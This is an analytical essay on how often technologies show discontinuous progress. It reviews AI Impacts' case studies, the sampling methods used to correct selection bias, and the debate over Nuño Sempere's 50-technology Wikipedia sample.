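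If penicillin caused a jump, it was probably in the total burden of treatment on the patient, including expense, time and suffering. AI Impacts had no figures for this burden, but tentatively guessed that there was no large discontinuity, because the arsenic drug Salvarsan had already been a huge improvement over mercury in 1910. Penicillin can therefore be a great advance and still fit the earlier trend.

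Someone had suggested that telecommunications performance was discontinuous when measured as the amount of data a link can carry multiplied by the distance it can cover. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found that, in data from 1840 to 2015, optical fibre, which carries signals as light, was 27 years ahead of an exponential trend. But a curve whose percentage growth rises over time fitted the data better, and against that curve there was no jump of more than ten years.

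The data also listed only broad types of system and left out the smaller improvements between them. The best electrical cables were better than the data showed, and the first optical fibres were worse. AI Impacts thought the real gap when fibre arrived was probably no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress. In January 2023 it added a note that the study contained uncorrected errors, which it thought unlikely to affect the conclusion.

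The smooth record for particle accelerators is more detailed because AI Impacts took it from a version of a commonly used physics chart that has many data points. People tend to remember landmark machines and inventions, so checking whether a technology deserves its reputation for sudden progress requires data on the ordinary improvements in between.

The researchers estimated that Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton ginned per person per day, but the data was too poor for Grace to call this robust. Two little-known gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appeared to be more than a thousand years ahead, though this may only reflect missing records of other early gins. American cotton production grew at the same very fast rate before and after Whitney's gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

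Breech-loading rifles, another suggested jump, fired no faster than some other guns of their time. When the printing press arrived, the doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the jump in production at that time was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries.

Grace's impression was that an invention's fame was somewhat, but not closely, connected to its tendency to cause a discontinuity. Nuclear weapons were famous and also caused one. By 2020, the search had led her to think discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had thought them rarer partly because so many suggestions failed when the researchers checked them. The researchers later received better suggestions and found many discontinuities where they were not specifically looking for them.

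### Features and purposes

Discontinuities were much more common in product features than in what AI Impacts calls performance proxies, which roughly measure how well a product serves its purpose. Thirteen of the 16 product features had discontinuities, accounting for 73 of the 88 found, and 11 had a large one. Two of the six performance proxies had one discontinuity each, and neither was large. Four of the eight technical features, such as light intensity, had at least one discontinuity.

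A value proxy, such as the explosive energy a dollar buys, also takes cost into account. There were only three value proxies, and none had a discontinuity. They were also particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could more easily have missed a jump.

One explanation is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, so that metric rises steadily if there are plenty of small improvements to find. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) suggests this as a reason the bomb was a jump in energy per kilogram but apparently not in energy per dollar. With development costs included, the nine bombs built by 1946 cost about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, roughly ten times the price of TNT.

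A related explanation is that people carry out a project as soon as it becomes a reasonable deal, so nobody leaves an extremely good deal untaken. Grace thinks the history of the bomb does not support this explanation. Hardly anyone had rejected nuclear weapons as too expensive, because even physicists generally did not think they were possible until a few years before 1945.

The Paris Gun and the Great Eastern suggest a further reason. A builder can get a jump in one feature by sacrificing others, as the German army did with the Paris Gun's accuracy and payload. This is harder with a metric that already counts the sacrifices. But progress on a metric closer to the final purpose is not always smoother. Grace points out that one aircraft could deliver a nuclear bomb, while delivering the same explosive power in ordinary bombs took many aircraft and crews, and these cost much more than the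 bombs. The total cost of destroying a target might therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

The groups are too small to settle the question. Of the 22 product trends in the comparison, 15 had a discontinuity. If the type of metric made no difference, at least 13 of those 15 would fall among the 16 features by chance about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes the trends are independent, and they are not. Four overlapping measures of structure height and two of warship size account for at least half of the 73 discontinuities, and the warship discontinuities disappear if the trend is hyperbolic.

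Features may also be easier to measure, which Grace notes would lead researchers to choose them more often and to find more of their jumps. Outside observers may also be better at spotting jumps in features, in which case the features they suggested would jump more often than most. The contrast between 13 of 16 and two of six is a reason to examine metrics close to people's real aims, but a poor basis for giving those metrics their own base rate.

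### A loose upper bound

AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. If the researchers' suspicions were better than guesses, an arbitrarily chosen trend should have less than a 32 percent chance of containing a large robust discontinuity in a comparable stretch of its history.

The researchers say they examined some trends only for limited periods, so they may have missed some jumps. Their data on American syphilis cases begins in 1941, just before the mass production of penicillin, and their series limited to optical fibre covers 25 years. For explosives they checked only Fat Man and did not look for earlier discontinuities.

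Another seven trends had so little data that the researchers were mostly testing whether a single development stood out. None of these showed a discontinuity, but the total of 38 includes them. Without them, 12 of 31 trends, or about 39 percent, would have a large robust discontinuity.

Short records and missing data lower the measured share, while selecting trends suspected of jumping raises it. The 32 percent is therefore an upper bound only if selection has the larger effect, which seems likely but can't be confirmed from this sample. The figure also applies only to periods like those the researchers examined, since a trend followed for longer has more chances to jump. Grace listed a more random sample of trends among the questions she left for later work.

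## Why smooth cases must be counted, and how to sample them

People who search for jumps will find too many of them relative to smooth cases, and the error can be large. In a hypothetical example, suppose 50 out of 1,000 technologies have had a discontinuity, a true base rate of 5 percent. Researchers ask the public for examples of sudden progress. Because jumps are memorable, people suggest 40 percent of the technologies that jumped, which is 20. They also suggest 3 percent of the other 950, or 28.5 on average, because some smooth technologies have a reputation for sudden progress.

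The researchers then measure every suggestion without error and find jumps in 20 of 48.5 technologies, or 41 percent, about eight times the true rate of 5 percent. Collecting more suggestions in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

### Correcting for the chance of selection

The researchers could correct their estimate if they knew how likely each technology was to enter the sample. A technology that jumped had a 40 percent chance, so each one in the sample represents 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 technologies. A smooth one had a 3 percent chance, so each represents about 33. The 20 jumps then count as 50 and the 28.5 smooth cases count as 950, which gives the correct rate of 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 percent.

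Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* describes the standard version, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It estimates a population total by dividing each sampled value by that unit's chance of selection and adding up the results. The errors average out to zero over many samples, however the values are distributed, as long as every unit had some chance of selection.

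For a base rate, only the ratio between the two chances matters:

true odds of a jump = odds in the sample ÷ (chance of selecting a jump ÷ chance of selecting a smooth case)

The odds are the number of jumps divided by the number of smooth cases. AI Impacts found a large robust discontinuity in 12 of its 38 trends, so the odds in its sample were 12 to 26. The corrected rate would be 19 percent if trends with such a jump were twice as likely as others to enter the sample, and about 4 percent if they were ten times as likely.

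Nobody knows the real ratio. A technology could enter the sample only if somebody thought of it, saw the request and replied, and if the researchers then found usable data. Nobody recorded how many technologies each person considered and dismissed as too gradual. AI Impacts also often set metrics aside after starting work on them. The search favoured suspected jumps, so the sample probably overstates how often discontinuities occur, but nobody knows by how much. Technologies too dull for anyone to suggest had no chance of selection, and weighting the other cases can't make up for their absence.

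### Which features predict a jump

Forecasters also need smooth cases to adjust a base rate for the features of the case at hand. Suppose that 60 percent of technologies that jumped relied on a newly discovered physical principle, as nuclear weapons did. If 60 percent of smooth technologies also relied on one, this feature would not help predict which technologies will jump.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with rare diseases, and often solve it with a case-control study. As *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* explains, the investigators collect people who already have the disease (the cases) and a sample of the population they came from (the controls). They then compare the two groups' past exposures. This saves them from following a large population for years, waiting for a few people to fall ill.

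The same 1,000 invented technologies show what such a study can and cannot do. Suppose they divide as follows:

| | Jumped | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new physical principle | 30 | 95 |
| Did not | 20 | 855 |

A researcher studies all 50 jumps and picks 50 smooth technologies at random. On average, five of those 50 will have used a new principle and 45 will not. The odds that a technology used a new principle are 30 to 20 among the jumps and 5 to 45 among the smooth cases, so they are 13.5 times higher among the jumps. A study with 200 smooth cases would give the same ratio. The full table gives it too, so the researcher has measured the association correctly from a tenth of the technologies.

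But the study can't show how likely a jump is. Half of its technologies jumped only because the researcher chose 50 of each kind. Of the 35 that used a new principle, 30 jumped, or 86 percent, while the true figure is 30 out of 125, or 24 percent. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the same warning about medicine, where investigators usually decide what proportion of their sample will be ill. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating Risk and Rate Levels, Ratios, and Differences in Case-Control Studies*, explain that the classic version of the design gives only a ratio of risks, and only by assuming the event is rare. To get probabilities, an investigator must also know how common the event is in the population, although King and Zeng developed methods for those who know this only roughly or not at all. A researcher who knew that the base rate of jumps was 5 percent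 could scale up the 50 smooth cases to 950 and recover the 24 percent.

Technologies that people suspected of jumping, but which turned out to be smooth, meet one requirement for controls in *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, which is that a control must be someone who would have counted as a case if the event had happened. If AI Impacts had found a jump in American syphilis deaths, for example, it would have recorded one. But these technologies may still be biased controls, because people may have suspected them because of the features under study. If half of the suspects used a new physical principle, compared with 10 percent of smooth technologies in general, the ratio in the example would fall from 13.5 to 1.5, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that new principles hardly matter.

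### Patterns found among breakthroughs

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns Korzekwa noticed while working on AI Impacts' case studies. He was interested in advances that brought important new capabilities, such as flight, the laser and penicillin. He left out many of the record-breaking buildings and ships, since they seemed to exist mainly because somebody wanted a large one and could build it.

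Korzekwa's first pattern is that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical use. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly from very scarce materials.

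He also found that progress often speeds up after a major advance. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Major advances also tend to follow smaller, less famous ones. The argon flash, an intense light source set off by explosives, came before the laser, in the early 1940s. Experts usually disagree about what will work until someone demonstrates it. Manhattan Project scientists' estimates of the bomb's power varied widely, and some expected it to fail entirely.

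Korzekwa acknowledges the objection that most of these technologies came from the discontinuities project, where they started as crowd-sourced candidates for discontinuities, and that the research favoured those with clear metrics. He had looked for some counterexamples but had done no serious statistical analysis, and he estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong.

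The objection matters much less for describing what usually happens around a distinct breakthrough, which was Korzekwa's main aim, than for using the patterns to predict a jump. Experts may disagree just as much before a small improvement or a failed project. Korzekwa also suggests that progress in many fields was accelerating between about 1700 and 1950, which could explain why rapid progress came before so many famous inventions. One could test this by checking whether progress also sped up in the same decades for technologies that never had a breakthrough.

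His sample does contain some useful comparisons. It includes penicillin, for which AI Impacts found no discontinuity, and he points out that computer hardware kept improving smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology. But he found these cases by chance, and a technology that improved through hundreds of small steps may have no "first version" to draw anyone's attention.

### Why smooth cases are hard to find

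Most written history of technology is about new inventions. In *From innovation to use* (1999), the historian David Edgerton argued that historians, at least in the English-speaking world, had mostly studied innovation and confused it with technology as a whole. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* (2007), he complains that standard accounts concentrate on large, highly visible technologies when they were new. They leave out things like corrugated iron, asbestos cement and hosepipes. He writes that Nazi military power owed more to the horse than to the V-2 rocket, and that the German army used horses more intensively than Napoleon's armies had. A sample taken from ordinary histories would be much more likely to include the rocket than the horse.

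Published lists of inventions have a similar problem. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) write in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that such lists take a lot of work and expertise to compile, and tend to exaggerate the importance of single inventions when much of the progress came from a long series of them.

Showing that a technology progressed smoothly also takes more data than showing that it jumped. AI Impacts could establish the jump in explosive power by weight from an incomplete list of earlier explosives. It could not have used that list to show that progress had been smooth until then, because any of the missing explosives might have been a jump. It had too few prices to measure a discontinuity in explosive energy per dollar, so that case is undetermined, and a researcher should not count it as smooth just because no jump appeared.

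Dropping undetermined cases biases the estimate upwards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten out of 100 technologies jumped. Researchers find enough data to confirm eight of the ten jumps, but only 45 of the 90 smooth cases. Among the technologies they can classify, eight out of 53 jumped, or 15 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. It would be safer to report a range, with the low end counting all the undetermined cases as smooth and the high end counting them all as jumps. Here the range would be 8 to 55 percent, which is too wide to be of much use but shows how little we can conclude from the data.

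A gap in the data can't contain a jump if the record at the end of the gap is only slightly better than the record at the start. AI Impacts therefore put less effort into such periods and concentrated on the years just before an apparent discontinuity.

### Lists made for other purposes

A researcher can avoid choosing technologies for their suddenness by drawing them at random from a list compiled for another reason (a sampling frame). Every technology on the list then has a known chance of selection, so the researcher can use inverse-probability weighting. The result applies only to the kind of technology on the list, and each kind of list leaves some technologies out.

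An encyclopedia's list of technologies covers many fields and is easy to use. Its editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities, but they chose technologies they considered notable, and a sudden advance can make a technology notable. A textbook includes more of a field's ordinary methods, though it may leave out abandoned ones. Official price series track everyday goods to measure inflation, and statisticians decide what to record before they know how prices will move. But a price series can miss improvements in quality, and it starts only when an agency begins collecting prices.

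Patents offer a much larger sampling frame. Singh and colleagues divided more than five million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into technology domains, each a body of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific knowledge. They used two classification systems, one American and one international, and grouped patents that fell into the same pair of classes. For example, 20,575 patents were in both the American class for internal-combustion engines and an international class for combustion engines, so that pair became a domain. Only two patents were in both the class for image projectors and the class for electrical switchboards. Chance would have produced about nine, so the researchers discarded that pair. They identified 1,757 domains of at least 100 patents each, which together contain 97 percent of the patents.

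This frame includes many technologies that historians would overlook, but it contains little data on their progress. Singh and colleagues report that researchers have reliable measurements of performance over time for only a little more than 30 domains, covering less than 15 percent of the patents. In some large fields, including software and clinical medicine, people have rarely measured performance over long periods. Singh and colleagues therefore estimate each domain's average rate of improvement from citations among its patents. An average rate can't reveal a jump, so anyone using the frame to count discontinuities would still have to find historical data for each domain sampled.

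Researchers would also have to decide whether every domain should count equally. The 114 largest domains hold 56 percent of the patents, while 1,153 small ones hold about 8 percent. A random sample of domains would therefore consist mostly of small specialities, whereas a random sample of patents would come mostly from large fields. If large fields jump more often, perhaps because they contain more technologies, the two methods will give different base rates. Each rate would correctly answer a different question, so researchers have to choose a method before looking at the results.

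### Choosing the metric before seeing the data

A researcher who samples technologies at random can still choose what to measure. AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a new cotton gin might affect. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of containing a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 34 percent. Metrics for one technology usually move together, so the real chance would be smaller, but someone who tries many metrics and reports the most dramatic will still overcount jumps.

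Critics of this kind of research have the opposite worry, that any development looks continuous on some metric if researchers can choose the metric and the period afterwards. Nuclear weapons look unremarkable in explosive energy per dollar, and the laser looks less sudden once the argon flash is included. If a researcher can always find a smooth curve, the claim that progress was continuous can never be wrong, so it can't help anyone forecast.

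The objection is correct about metrics chosen afterwards, but a researcher can answer it by choosing the metric before looking at any data. Someone who had chosen explosive power per unit weight would have had to record a jump in 1945, whatever happened to the cost. Someone who had chosen energy per dollar would have had to report whatever that metric showed. Both metrics are defensible. Grace suggested that cost might be the better measure of progress if the aim was to cause explosions cheaply, but weight matters a great deal if an aircraft has to carry the bomb.

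Researchers will find it difficult to choose a metric for a famous technology without being influenced by what they already know about it. A general rule helps, such as always using the measure that buyers or users mentioned most often before the period under study, and someone who has not seen the data can apply it. If two metrics seem equally important, researchers can keep both and report a separate rate for each.

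The researcher also has to fix the length of time that counts as a single advance, because almost any jump could be made to disappear by measuring it over short enough intervals. For example, ten improvements in one year, each worth nine years of earlier progress, contain no discontinuity if measured separately, but together they put the metric almost 90 years ahead of its trend.

These rules prevent a researcher from choosing the answer, but they don't guarantee that the chosen metric is the one that matters. A technology can improve smoothly on a sensible metric and still surprise people who were not following that metric.

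### Independent raters

Some judgments will remain, such as whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a jump to count as robust. It helps if two people make them separately, as Singh and colleagues did when describing what each of 90 patent domains was about. One author relied partly on the official definitions of the patent classes, and the other mostly on the titles and abstracts of individual patents. Their descriptions clearly agreed in about 90 percent of cases, and they settled the rest by examining sample patents together.

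Raters may agree less about jumps, because judging a trend is harder than naming a technology. A high rate of agreement can be misleading when jumps are rare. Two people who each labelled 10 percent of technologies as jumps at random would still agree 82 percent of the time, mostly about smooth cases. Researchers should therefore report how often raters agreed on the jumps. They can also remove the names from the graphs, so that raters don't know which technology each curve shows.

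### Two-stage sampling

Building a long historical series can take weeks, and most technologies drawn at random will probably be smooth. Two-stage sampling, also called two-phase or double sampling, reduces this work without bringing back the bias of a search by suggestion. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* describes how medical investigators give everyone in the sample a cheap, imperfect test, and then give a subset a more expensive and more accurate one. Lohr, in *Two phase sampling*, mentions a study that used the method to estimate how many Vietnam-era veterans in American veterans' hospitals had served in Vietnam.

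For technologies, the cheap test could be an hour of reading about each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher draws 500 technologies from a suitable list. After a quick look, the researcher flags 100 as possible jumps and leaves 400 unflagged. The researcher then picks 40 technologies at random from each group and measures them carefully:

| | Technologies | Measured | Jumps found | Share | Estimated jumps in group |
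|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 40 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Total | 500 | 80 | 17 | | 50 |

The estimated base rate is 50 out of 500, or 10 percent. Dividing the 17 jumps by the 80 technologies measured would give 21 percent, because the researcher measured a much larger share of the flagged group. *Multi-phase sampling* describes the general method, in which the first stage measures the size of each group and the second estimates the average within it. The calculation is also a form of inverse-probability weighting with known probabilities. A flagged technology had a 40 percent chance of careful measurement, so each jump found in that group counts as 2.5, while an unflagged one had a 10 percent chance, so the single jump found there counts as 10.

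The researcher has to measure unflagged technologies even though they produce few jumps. Measuring only the flagged group and assuming the others were smooth would give 40 out of 500, or 8 percent. The second stage also tests the quick look, which in this example caught about 40 of an estimated 50 jumps.

The estimate's weakness is that it depends heavily on one unflagged jump. Finding none would have made it 8 percent, and finding two would have made it 12 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, one jump among 40 technologies is compatible with anything from one to about 50 jumps among all 400 unflagged technologies. So even if the figure for the flagged group were exactly right, the base rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 percent. Measuring 160 unflagged technologies and finding four jumps would leave the estimate at 10 percent, but narrow the range for the unflagged group to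 between 4 and about 21 jumps.

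## Fifty technologies drawn from a Wikipedia list

In his essay *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took up a request from AI Impacts to look for technologies that might have caused discontinuous progress "on any metric". In 2020 he tried a different approach, taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and asking whether each had ever shown discontinuous progress.

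Sempere thought Wikipedia's editors most likely weren't thinking about discontinuities when they compiled the list. It includes furniture, hearing aids, roller coasters and portable gas stoves, which few people would mention if asked for examples of sudden progress. Sempere acknowledged that the editors may have favoured technologies that came easily to mind, or that mattered most in the English-speaking world. He considered the list mildly imperfect but good enough.

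Sempere rated all 50 technologies himself, mostly after reading their Wikipedia entries. He did not collect historical measurements, calculate years of progress or set a numerical threshold for a jump. This was partly deliberate, because he wanted a rate for all discontinuities, including those that nobody had measured. For each technology, he recorded whether there had plausibly been a discontinuity and, if so, how big it was:

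| | Big | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Possible discontinuity | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Probably none | | | | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 11 | 50 |

The 12 big cases make up 24 percent of the sample. They are aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA.

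Sempere also derived a lower figure from AI Impacts' finding that 32 percent of its trends had large robust discontinuities. He assumed that about a third of his big cases would turn out to be large and robust if studied more thoroughly. That leaves about four technologies out of 50, or 8 percent, though he did not work out which four. He also suspected that the robustness requirement was too strict, because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous data. He was surprised that AI Impacts had not classed the fall in book prices after the European printing press as large and robust. He therefore put the chance that a technology has a big discontinuity at some point in its history between 8 and 24 percent.

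### The ratings and the reasons for them

Sempere published his ratings, with brief reasons, in *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020). The database also gives rough dates for when each technology became available and then reached three levels of quality. Three of the big cases and three of the smooth ones look like this:

| | Rating | Reason given | Available | Decent | Pretty good | Really good |
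|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Yes, big | New refining processes made it cheap | 1856 | 1900 | 1900 | 1950 |
| Radar | Yes, big | Extremely fast development during the war | 1935 | 1941 | 1941 | 1941 |
| Transistor | Maybe, big | A new type, the MOSFET, made integrated circuits possible | 1953 | 1969 | 1975 | 1990 |
| Hearing aids | Probably not | None | 1634 | 1850 | 1920 | 1985 |
| Photography | Probably not | None | 1839 | 1860 | 1900 | 1963 |
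| Telephone | Probably not | None, but the automatic switchboard is a possible exception | 1877 | 1877 | 1915 | 1970 |

Sempere eventually decided that the dates were not very useful. He often lacked the information to fill them in, and they required him to judge a technology's absolute quality, when for the most part he could only compare it with its present state. But they are the closest thing in the database to a record of progress, and they support some ratings better than others. By his dates, radar took six years to go from available to really good, and photography took more than a century.

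The dates for aluminium fit its rating less well. Sempere based the rating on the drop in price from the Bayer and Hall–Héroult processes of the 1880s, but he gave 1950 as the date when aluminium became both available and cheap. He may have meant cheap by modern standards. A price series would show whether there was a jump and how big it was.

The smooth ratings have even less evidence behind them. Sempere wrote only "Probably not" about discontinuities in hearing aids and photography. The dates are consistent with gradual improvement, but a technology can take a century to become good and still have made most of its progress in one year. These ratings mean that Sempere did not notice a jump in an encyclopedia entry, which is weaker evidence than AI Impacts had for the smooth progress of particle accelerators.

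He also rated some similar cases differently. He rated oscilloscopes "probably not", writing that there had been many advances in the last century and that any of them could have been a discontinuity. He rated sound recording "maybe" for almost the same reason, adding that magnetic tape was much better than what came before. He noted that he was particularly unsure about oscilloscopes and hardly knew the fields of chromatography and bladed weapons.

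Sempere's size ratings don't correspond to AI Impacts' categories either. He rated the jump in glassmaking as medium, but according to a passage he copied into the database, a bottle-blowing machine introduced in 1905 cut the cost of a gross of bottles from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. If the cost had previously been falling by 1 percent a year, this drop would equal at least 270 years of progress, enough for a large discontinuity. The real trend may have been different, and bottles are only one glass product. Still, some of his medium cases could represent more years of progress than some of his big ones.

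### Sampling error and rating error

Even with perfect ratings, a sample of 50 would give only a rough estimate. For 12 jumps out of 50, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, runs from about 14 to 37 percent.

The interval assumes that the 50 technologies are independent random draws, but Sempere claimed only that they were roughly random, and some of them overlap. For example, one of the two jumps he identified in radio was the fall in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so the transistor contributes to two of the 12 big cases. Rockets and spaceflight are also closely related. The sample therefore contains somewhat less information than 50 independent technologies would.

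The interval also leaves out rating error, which could matter just as much. Suppose a rater recognises every big jump but also reports a jump for 10 percent of the technologies that never had one. If the true rate is about 16 percent, this rater will report 24 percent on average. Rating more technologies would narrow the interval but not reduce this error.

Sempere suspected that he had seen too many discontinuities, since someone interested in them might be too ready to find them. He suggested pooling the judgments of many people. But a single rater can also miss jumps. Sempere rated cryptography as medium because of the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once. A reader argued that the real discontinuity came in 1976 with Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers communicate securely even if someone is monitoring the channel. Before then, it was not clear that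 this was possible. If a second rater agreed and considered that jump big, the count would rise to 13.

### Two stages of one selection process

Korzekwa, replying to Sempere, explained that Sempere's 24 percent and AI Impacts' 32 percent measure different stages of one selection process. He said AI Impacts did quick research on the suggestions it received to find the strong candidates, then measured these and picked out the large, robust discontinuities.

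The 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that passed all the later tests. Sempere's quick reading of encyclopedia entries was more like the earlier stages, so his 24 percent roughly estimates how many technologies would become strong candidates. The share of all technologies with a large robust discontinuity is therefore 24 percent of 32 percent, or about 8 percent. Sempere made the same calculation, which works only if his big cases are about as promising as the candidates that AI Impacts measured.

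Korzekwa could partly check this, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as big jumps and one as a possible medium jump. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. Korzekwa left out the medium case, which gives three out of seven, or 43 percent. If the same share of all 12 big cases were large robust discontinuities, there would be about five among the 50 technologies, or 10 percent.

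Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to show that a share of one third is wrong. If the true share were 32 percent, researchers would find exactly three discontinuities in eight cases about 27 percent of the time, and exactly two about 28 percent of the time. He took the result as a sign that his assumption was about right.

That reading is fair, but such a small comparison also fits very different assumptions. The 95 percent Wilson interval for three out of eight runs from 14 to 69 percent. Even if exactly 24 percent of technologies are strong candidates, the share with a large robust discontinuity could be anywhere from 3 to 17 percent.

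Korzekwa still thought that 8 percent might be too high, because some entries, such as robotics, cover many more technologies than others, such as condoms. Most broad fields might contain at least one jump even if jumps in individual technologies are very rare, so the rate for fields would overstate the rate for single technologies. This is plausible, but when Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow fields, he found big jumps equally common in both.

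### Shah's review of the twelve big cases

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought 24 percent was a fairly reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big discontinuity at some point in its history. He was less convinced that the 12 cases are informative about AI, and went through them one by one. He warned that he knew very little about most of these fields and had not read most of the Wikipedia pages.

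| | Sempere's reason | Shah's response |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers | A first appearance, with little effect on things people cared about |
| Nuclear weapons | The first atomic bomb, then the hydrogen bomb | Accepts it, as a first appearance based on new physics |
| Petroleum | Its use took off from about 1850 | A change in usage |
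| Printing | Gutenberg's press | Accepts it |
| Spaceflight | The start of the space race | Accepts it, as a first appearance based on new physics |
| Rockets | Large gains in accuracy and efficiency | Inclined to accept it, but wants numbers |
| Aluminium | Cheaper refining | Probably accepts it |
| Radar | Extremely fast wartime development | More effort produced more progress |
| Radio | Marconi's use of radio waves, then cheap transistor sets | Fast progress from frequent innovations |
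| Automobile | Ford's faster production | Unsurprising, since few people had worked on production speed |
| Transistor | The MOSFET | Does not sound like a discontinuity |
| PCR | The method was itself the discontinuity | A first appearance, or close to one |

Shah classified four of the 12 as first appearances. AI Impacts counts a first appearance only if it causes a jump in some broader metric. PCR might qualify if someone measured the time or cost of copying a given piece of DNA before and after PCR was invented. Sempere's database marks nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR as jumps at the beginning of a technology, but not aviation, whose history he traced to long before the Wright brothers.

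Shah expects steady progress where many people have worked hard on something, because they have usually already found the easy improvements. But hardly anyone was trying to maximise petroleum use, and usage of a product can rise quickly whenever it replaces a worse one. Shah wanted to know instead whether heating a home or travelling a long distance had suddenly become much easier.

He accepted printing as a discontinuity, but thought that even in this case little effort had gone into the problem beforehand. He estimated that Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year when the press arrived, using about 25,000 person-years of labour. He presumed that much less labour went into finding a better way to make them.

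Sempere explained the jump in printing by saying that the Chinese had developed the technology for a much more difficult script, and that it became far more efficient when Europeans applied it to the Latin alphabet. Another reader objected that European printers almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones. Gutenberg's system for mass-producing metal type had no Chinese precedent, and European printers benefited from cheap paper made in water-powered mills. Sempere conceded that his explanation was probably wrong. The exchange shows that some of the ratings were based on little investigation, although a jump can be real even if the rater misunderstands its cause.

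Shah attributed radar's rapid progress to the effort behind it. Sempere agreed that radar went through several wartime versions, each better than the last, and that governments paid for a lot of parallel work. He still counted radar because progress was so fast, and noted that German submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it. Jumps that result from funded effort still belong in the count, but forecasters may be able to anticipate them by tracking spending.

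For radio, Shah relied on AI Impacts' finding of smooth progress in telecommunications. But he had some sympathy for the complaint that the researchers had found a curve to make the data look smooth, and said he would not have chosen that curve in advance. His doubts about radio therefore depend partly on the choice of trend.

Shah was at least inclined to accept printing, rockets and aluminium as relevant to AI, and they make up 6 percent of the 50 technologies. Adding nuclear weapons and spaceflight raises the share to 10 percent. But neither figure is a proper base rate, because Shah applied his conditions only to the technologies that had jumped. If jumps in neglected areas do not count, then technologies that progressed smoothly but that few people were trying to improve, perhaps including the portable gas stove, should not count either. Removing them would shrink the denominator and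 raise the rate, but nobody has worked out how many of the other 38 technologies this would affect.

### The dispute over the MOSFET

The transistor is the only big case that Sempere rated as "maybe". A transistor is a small electronic switch or amplifier, and the MOSFET is a type invented in 1959. Sempere credited the MOSFET with making integrated circuits possible and starting Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He considered MOSFETs substantially better than the earlier bipolar transistors because manufacturers could make them much smaller.

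Shah pointed out that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than bipolar transistors. MOSFETs only became about a twentieth of the size in the 1990s, after decades of further work. Sempere accepted that they had been worse in their first years. His own dates also suggest gradual improvement, with transistors becoming decent in 1969 and really good in 1990.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that people plausibly care about how many computations a dollar buys. He cited data published by the economist William Nordhaus in 2007, in which the cost of a computation fell at about the same rate before and after 1959, without a break.

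An unchanged rate around 1959 is not conclusive, because a device that was worse at first would have affected the cost of computing only later. One would also need to check the years when manufacturers began using MOSFETs in large numbers. But if the size advantage built up over decades, there may have been no single advance big enough to count as a jump on that metric either. The MOSFET can be one of the most important inventions in the history of computing and still be a smooth case. Reclassifying it as smooth would reduce Sempere's count to 11 out of 50, or 22 percent.

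### What the list settles and what it leaves open

Sempere's main improvement was to include technologies regardless of whether their progress looked sudden. The 18 he rated as smooth are in the denominator because Wikipedia's editors had listed them, and anyone can rate the same 50 again.

The list contains some strange entries, including perpetual motion machines and nanotechnology. Nobody has built a working perpetual motion machine, and Sempere wrote that nanotechnology "hasn't even gotten started". Neither had much chance to show discontinuous progress, but leaving both out would raise the share of big cases only from 24 to 25 percent. The list also has separate entries for the diesel car, the automobile and the internal combustion engine, although they share much of their history.

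The list's omissions may matter more. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014, updated 2020) covers the ten events with large robust discontinuities. Only three fall within Sempere's 50 fields: the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. The other seven involve tall structures, bridges, large surface ships, the telegraph, artillery and superconductors, none of which has an entry among the 50. AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so it unsurprisingly found some elsewhere. But a list with more structures and materials, and fewer consumer products, could give a different rate even if the same person rated it in the same way.

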